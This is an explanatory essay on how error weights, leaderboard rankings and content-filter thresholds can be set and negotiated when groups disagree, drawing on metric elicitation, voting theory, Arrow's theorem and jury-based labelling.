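A ranking can look robust if a stability test includes too few weightings. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Its ranking hardly changed under equal weights, with a correlation of 0.99, but under another weighting the correlation was only 0.50. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models by their internal activity, found that rankings held up under the mean, median and maximum but not always under the minimum.

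Close scores need particular care. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) examined models from different developers whose scores were within one percentage point of each other. In four of five benchmarks, changing the mix of questions reversed their order more often than chance would explain, although the overall rankings were stable.

Testers can report the weight at which two models swap places. In *StoreBench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash led GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.552 to 0.538 when reliability made up 20% of the score, but trailed by 0.608 to 0.619 when it made up 40%, with the extra weight taken from business results. Since the score is a weighted average, the two would tie when reliability makes up about 31%. A shop owner can more easily decide whether reliability should count for more or less than 31% than whether 20% or 40% is "correct". *Epistemic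 Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of how far models change their style on request, more simply lists which places in its ranking stay the same when the weights change and which don't.

Other leaderboards let readers change the weights. *Dynaboard* (2021) was an early one. An engineer who needed a small, fast model could change the ranking by giving more weight to speed and memory. On *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025), users pick the languages that matter to them. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) trains models to predict individual preferences, so each user can have a separate ranking.

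In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool of this kind from 135,634 votes on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models. About 30% of the requests concerned software or AI, so the overall ranking mostly suited developers. None of the eight Claude models ranked in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for processing and analysing data. Users of the tool can choose topics, give some of them double weight and read the requests behind each score.

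Ten professionals and graduate students tried the tool, and some took small sample sizes into account without being prompted. One ignored a model's 100% win rate because it was based on too few votes, and another combined related topics to get more data. Less experienced users might be less careful, and ten people are too few to show how often users in general would take these precautions.

Users can change how much each topic counts, but not who voted or what the voters rewarded. When one model got a mathematics problem right and the other got it wrong, voters who picked a winner chose the correct answer only 74% of the time. A school that gave mathematics all the weight would therefore still get a ranking based partly on style. If it gave the weight to political questions, the ranking would reflect the preferences of the people who voted.

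Adjustable weights also make it easy to find a flattering result. With suitable weights, the makers of 23 different models could each have advertised first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a warning by Andrea Saltelli, who studies composite scores, that such scores can be built to support any story if their sensitivity isn't tested. The best protection is for testers to fix the groups and the range of weights before seeing any results, then publish results for the whole range. Customers could then see how a model performs under their own weights, even if the company quotes only its favourite.

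Some objections to a system don't depend on its error rates. Barocas and colleagues point out that people may see face recognition as a threat whether it works well or badly. Someone who doesn't want the police to search for faces has no preferred weight w for false matches against missed ones, and no point on the curve would address their objection.

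## Collecting weights from groups and deciding when they disagree

Readers of a decision curve can each use their own weight, but some decisions need a single threshold for everyone. Whoever sets it has to find out how each group weighs the errors and decide what to do if the groups disagree.

### Asking for a number or a choice

People find it hard to say how much worse one error is than the other when asked directly. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, interviewed ten people about software that predicts whether a patient has cancer. All ten knew whether they thought a false positive or a false negative was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse.

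People find it easier to choose between two sets of results than to state a weight. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) develops *metric elicitation*, a method that works out a person's weight from such choices. The method relies on two facts. Each weight has one best threshold, so finding that threshold reveals the weight. The person also likes the results less the further the threshold moves from the best one in either direction.

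Suppose a moderator has a w of 4 but has never put it into numbers. Her best threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The tester has a filter with calibrated scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 3,200 posts, half of them harmful. The first round uses five thresholds:

| Threshold | Misses | Wrongful flags | Total cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 900 | 1,300 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
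| 0.75 | 900 | 100 | 3,700 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 0 | 6,400 |

The moderator compares two neighbouring thresholds at a time, seeing only the misses and wrongful flags that each produces. She prefers the results at 0.25 to those at 0 and at 0.5, so her best threshold must be between 0 and 0.5. The tester discards the rest of the range, divides what remains into quarters and asks again.

| Round | Range searched | Threshold she likes best | Range kept |
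|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.156 to 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.156 to 0.219 | 0.203 | 0.188 to 0.219 |

The search stops when the range is no wider than 0.05. The midpoint of that range is 0.203, which gives a w of 3.9, close to the true 4. Each round takes four comparisons, but *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) notes that three are enough. With three, the moderator would answer at most 15 questions.

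When Ali and colleagues used this method, the answers implied a w of 6 or 7 for six of the ten people, about 2 for two others and about 31 for the last two. Each person then chose from each of 15 more random pairs, and their estimated weight predicted between 73% and 100% of their choices. This accuracy is hard to judge because Ali and colleagues had no other method to compare it with, and some choices may have been easy to predict just from knowing that a person minds misses more than false alarms.

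The method is also imprecise for high weights because it searches in equal steps of the threshold. An estimate of 31 could mean any w from 20 to 63, while an estimate of 6.1 could only mean a w from 5.4 to 7. A tester who expects high weights should therefore continue the search for longer.

Metric elicitation also assumes that people have a stable weight and accept the labels. The Finns who answered questions about passenger screening didn't seem to have one. A tester could repeat the search with a different base rate to see whether the weight stays the same. The participants in the cancer study wanted to know more about how each error would affect the patient. Testers should probably tell them, though the description could sway their answers.

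### What the tool is for

A weight collected for one tool may not suit another. The Data Culture Group's *Beyond Accuracy* describes software that searches the news on behalf of Pregnancy Justice, an American legal organisation that tracks criminal charges related to pregnancy, pregnancy loss or birth. In this case, a positive is an article the software sends to the organisation's staff.

The group, at Northeastern University, was alarmed to find that nearly 40% of the articles sent were irrelevant. It called this the "false positive rate", but the figure is a share of the flagged articles, not a false positive rate as defined earlier. Retraining the software on labels from Pregnancy Justice's staff cut this share from 55% to 10% in one experiment. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.8 would also have reduced it, but the software would have missed some relevant articles.

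When the developers explained this trade-off, the staff said they wanted the false positives. Articles about related policies and other criminal cases helped them understand the wider situation.

An article that helps its reader is hardly an error, so this need not mean that w is very high. Developers who looked only at the 40% would have fixed something the users didn't consider a problem. The staff could only mark each article as relevant or not relevant, so they couldn't record that it was useful but not about a case. With a third label, the developers could have asked how many *useless* articles the staff would read to avoid missing one case.

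People may also want different error rates from a tool they control than from one that acts by itself. Fischer, Metz and colleagues (2024), in *MULTI-CASE*, showed eleven experts in law enforcement and security a prototype that searches documents, recordings and videos for links between people and events. For tools that an analyst steers, the experts wanted fewer missed links, because an analyst can check a false link but never sees a missed one. For automated tools, they wanted fewer false links, because these could seriously harm an innocent person.

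Fischer and colleagues attribute this view to only three of the eleven participants, two investigators and an ethics adviser. All eleven took part in the same three-hour session, so they may have influenced one another. The reasoning is still convincing, because the same investigator could honestly give a w of 20 for one tool and 0.5 for another. A tester should therefore ask about a particular tool and describe who checks its output. The checks also have to work, and they didn't always work in British police face matching.

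The ethics adviser pointed out that innocent people and an analyst would disagree about which kind of error is worse. Asking only a tool's users therefore leaves out many of the people harmed by its false alarms.

### Talking it through

People may change their minds when they hear other people's reasons. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 18 people who had no background in AI. The participants used a program that explained eight measures of whether software treats loan applicants fairly. A positive meant the software predicted that the applicant had good credit.

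The participants did not agree on a favourite metric. Seven chose one that compares groups, such as men and women, among applicants who are alike in a relevant respect, such as employment. Six chose one that checks whether the prediction would change if only the applicant's age, gender or foreign worker status changed. Five chose one that checks whether similar applicants get similar predictions. These figures include two people who had a tie for first choice. The metric that researchers use most compares how often each group gets a favourable prediction, and nobody ranked it first.

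Only two of the 18 people chose a metric that compares error rates as their favourite. The others preferred metrics that depend on what the software predicts, not on whether the prediction is right. A tester who began by asking for w would have missed what most of these people cared about.

The participants then formed three teams, with similar people in different teams, and tried to agree. One person didn't attend.

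| Team | How it negotiated | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority votes | Split three to three over the last two metrics, then agreed to use one first and the other if somebody complained |
| 2 | Each member explained their choices, then voted | Nobody changed their mind and a rule of unanimity caused deadlock, so the team combined three metrics |
| 3 | Debate | A few members dominated, and the team combined two metrics in the opposite order from team 1 |

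The researchers had told the teams that everyone should approve the result, so it isn't surprising that all three teams reached a compromise. The study shows that people without technical training can negotiate about metrics, but it doesn't show that their values converged.

In *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), 26 people without AI expertise chose different metrics for different contexts. The limits they set on acceptable unfairness varied widely but were stricter than usual. This also suggests that asking one question about one metric is too crude.

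Teams can't combine two thresholds as easily as two metrics, but team 1's idea of a second check after a complaint could work for a content filter. A platform could hide posts that score above a low threshold, delete only those above a high one, and have a person review the posts in between if their authors appeal.

### One filter for two countries

Suppose a platform runs the same filter in two countries. People in Country 1 have a w of 1, and people in Country 10 have a w of 10. People in both countries agree about which posts are harmful, and each country has 10,000 posts, 500 of them harmful. The filter has three possible thresholds. The highest produces the same errors as filter B in the earlier example, and the lowest produces the same errors as filter A.

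| Threshold | Misses | Wrongful removals | Cost in Country 1 | Cost in Country 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 95 | 245 | 1,595 |
| Middle | 90 | 190 | 280 | 1,090 |
| Low | 50 | 380 | 430 | 880 |

The simplest solution is a separate threshold for each country. Country 1 gets the high threshold and Country 10 gets the low one, so neither has to compromise. This is possible when the platform can hide a post in one country and leave it visible in the other.

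Countries can't each have their own threshold when one decision applies everywhere. If a platform deletes an account, the account disappears in every country. If a company releases a model for anyone to download, it can't control which refusal threshold people use in each country. Even when countries can have separate thresholds, harm can cross borders. A chatbot that explains to someone in one country how to make a poison may endanger people in another. If the first country sets the threshold alone, it decides how much risk people in the second must accept.

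Another option is a shared minimum standard, with local choice above it. If the platform had to find at least 80% of harmful posts everywhere, Country 1 could no longer choose the high threshold, which finds only 70%. It would choose the middle one, which finds 82%, and its cost would rise from 245 to 280. Country 10 could keep the low threshold. But if negotiators also capped the false positive rate at 3%, the low threshold would be ruled out too, because it wrongly removes 4% of harmless posts. Both countries would then have to use the middle threshold.

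When the countries have to share a threshold, adding up the harm from errors in each doesn't show which threshold is best, because the weights don't show which country's harm is larger. The low threshold causes the least total harm if a wrongful removal is equally bad in both countries, but the middle threshold does if a miss is equally bad in both.

Bargaining avoids this comparison, because each country only has to compare an offer with what it would get without a deal. Suppose the platform would otherwise toss a coin between the high and low thresholds. Country 1 would have an expected loss of 337.5 and Country 10 an expected loss of 1,237.5, so both would prefer the middle threshold. But if the platform would otherwise keep the high threshold, Country 1 would have no reason to give it up. Country 10 would have to offer something in return, perhaps money for human review of removals in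 Country 1. The result therefore depends on which country benefits if the talks fail.

### Voting and Arrow's theorem

The countries could also vote. Two countries would tie, but a third with a w of 3 would break the tie. It would like the middle threshold best, so that threshold would beat each of the others by two votes to one.

This works because voters have *single-peaked* preferences, meaning each has one favourite threshold and likes the others less the further they are from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that when an odd number of people have such preferences, majority votes always produce a consistent ranking. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other.

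The encyclopedia also describes a fix for an even number of voters: add a "phantom" voter whose preferences everyone knows in advance. In the dispute between Country 1 and Country 10, the phantom would have the deciding vote, so whoever wrote its preferences would in effect choose the threshold.

Majority voting also ignores how strongly people feel, and somebody has to decide whether each country or each person gets a vote. If each person gets one, the majority can outvote the people harmed by the errors, as it would outvote claimants in a national vote on benefit software.

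Voting becomes harder when the options don't lie along a single line. Suppose three people rank options A, B and C from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses a majority vote to one of the others.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century that this isn't just a fault of majority voting. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, and set five conditions:

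- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person always gets their way.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow showed that no rule meets all five conditions, but groups can still make decisions that are neither arbitrary nor dictated by one person. The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options. It also doesn't apply to a vote on a single threshold, because preferences are single-peaked and the rule therefore doesn't need to handle every combination of rankings.

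A rule can also avoid the problem if it uses more information than rankings. If the countries could agree on how bad a wrongful removal in one country is compared with a wrongful removal in the other, they could add up the harm to both from each option and choose the option with the lowest total.

Without such an agreement, the choice of voting rule can decide the winner. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) has an example with 23 voters. Eight put A first, nine put B first and six put C first, so B wins if only first choices count. A beats B 12 to 11 in a runoff. C wins if each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second.

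The same problem affects leaderboards that combine several measures. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated each measure as a voter and studied language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They searched through sets of three measures and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

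Those circles were uncommon. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of models, measures and subjects, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. Circles were more common when the measures conflicted. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the ranking was consistent only 81% of the time.

For the remaining cases, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, testers can publish the smallest set of models in which each member beats every model outside the set. Groups of people could use the same procedure to narrow a long list of filters, then bargain over those that remain.

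Discussion can also help. The encyclopedia cites evidence that it sometimes brings people's preferences closer to single-peaked. People may still want different thresholds afterwards, but they are more likely to agree on what they are choosing between.

### Choosing the jury

Evaluators can also choose whose judgments count and state that choice. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system for this from 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. A positive is a comment the system labels toxic.

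The user chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system predicts how each person in the dataset would rate a new comment, then draws 100 juries with that makeup. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury and uses the median of those averages as the verdict. Because it models individuals, it avoids treating all women or all conservatives as having the same opinion.

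Gordon and colleagues analysed 16 juries designed by moderators from Discord and Reddit. The share of non-white people on these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. On average, a jury's verdict differed from an ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments, mostly ones on which the original raters had disagreed more than usual. The two systems also differed in design, so the choice of jurors may not account for all of the disagreement.

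A jury still needs a weight, because somebody has to decide how many objections are enough to remove a post. Jurors from Country 1 and Country 10 could fill six seats each and still disagree about that number.

An evaluator can also choose a jury that will give the answer they want. Gordon and colleagues warn that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries so that the people affected can object. The ordinary method also has a jury, though an unstated one, made up of whoever happened to label the data, and in this dataset it was 74% white.

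### Should there be one standard?

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes alignment as partly a search for fair principles for including people's different values. One possible principle is that everyone should use the same error weight. Most of the good arguments for a common standard support something weaker than one threshold for everyone.

To compare filters, countries need the same posts, labels and error counts, but they don't need the same weight. If Country 1 and Country 10 use different weights, one may call a new filter an improvement and the other a step back. Both can still use the table above to judge all three thresholds.

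A more serious argument is that majorities shouldn't be able to trade away other people's rights. Suppose most of the 380 wrongful removals at Country 10's preferred threshold affect one religious minority. The majority could then choose a w of 10 while bearing few of the wrongful removals itself. The best reply is that rights protect the targets of threats as well as people who write harmless posts, so they can't determine a single weight. Rights do justify limits on both kinds of error, which the platform should check for the worst-affected group and not just on average. That supports a shared minimum standard with local choice above it.

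Governments may also claim to speak for citizens they haven't asked. If Country 10's government wants to silence its critics, it has a reason to report a high w and to label criticism as harmful. A common standard would give the platform grounds to refuse. However, large companies or powerful states would probably write that standard, and people in Country 10 can't vote them out. It would be better for an independent body to collect weights directly from citizens, though this won't work where people are afraid to answer honestly.

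The last argument for a common standard is that national weights stereotype people. Risk attitudes and judgments of offensive comments varied widely within countries or regions, so many people in Country 10 may have a w of 1. But a single global weight wouldn't suit them all either. Where a filter only affects what its user sees, the platform can let each person choose. It can't do that for a face search, because the person who chooses the threshold isn't the one who suffers from a false match.

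The main argument against a common standard is that it makes people accept somebody else's priorities. Errors under the low threshold would be 76% worse for Country 1 than under its preferred threshold, and errors under the high threshold would be 81% worse for Country 10 than under its own. Even the middle threshold would be 14% worse for Country 1 and 24% worse for Country 10. If the platform can set separate thresholds, it needs a good reason to impose a common one.

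Supporters of a common standard can reply that nobody has shown real countries differ this much. The surveys of criminal trials and online speech didn't measure weights for content filters, and some apparent differences in values come from labels, skill or institutions. If the true weights were 2 and 4 instead of 1 and 10, both countries would prefer the middle threshold. Before it builds two systems, the platform should measure the weights and check whether the difference would change the choice of threshold.

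Critics also point out that the same error can do more harm in one place than another. A missed call to violence, for example, may be far more dangerous in a country close to civil war. A common standard could allow for this by fixing the method for setting the threshold rather than the threshold itself, so that each country would enter its own base rate and estimate of the harm. But countries could disagree about the estimates, and a government could exaggerate the danger to justify more removals.

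Finally, people affected by the errors should have a say in how many there are. For posts that the platform can hide country by country, this favours separate thresholds within shared limits. For account deletions, it favours a joint decision, because the errors affect people in both countries. The middle threshold is then a reasonable choice, since it is the only one that both countries would prefer to a coin toss between their favourite thresholds.
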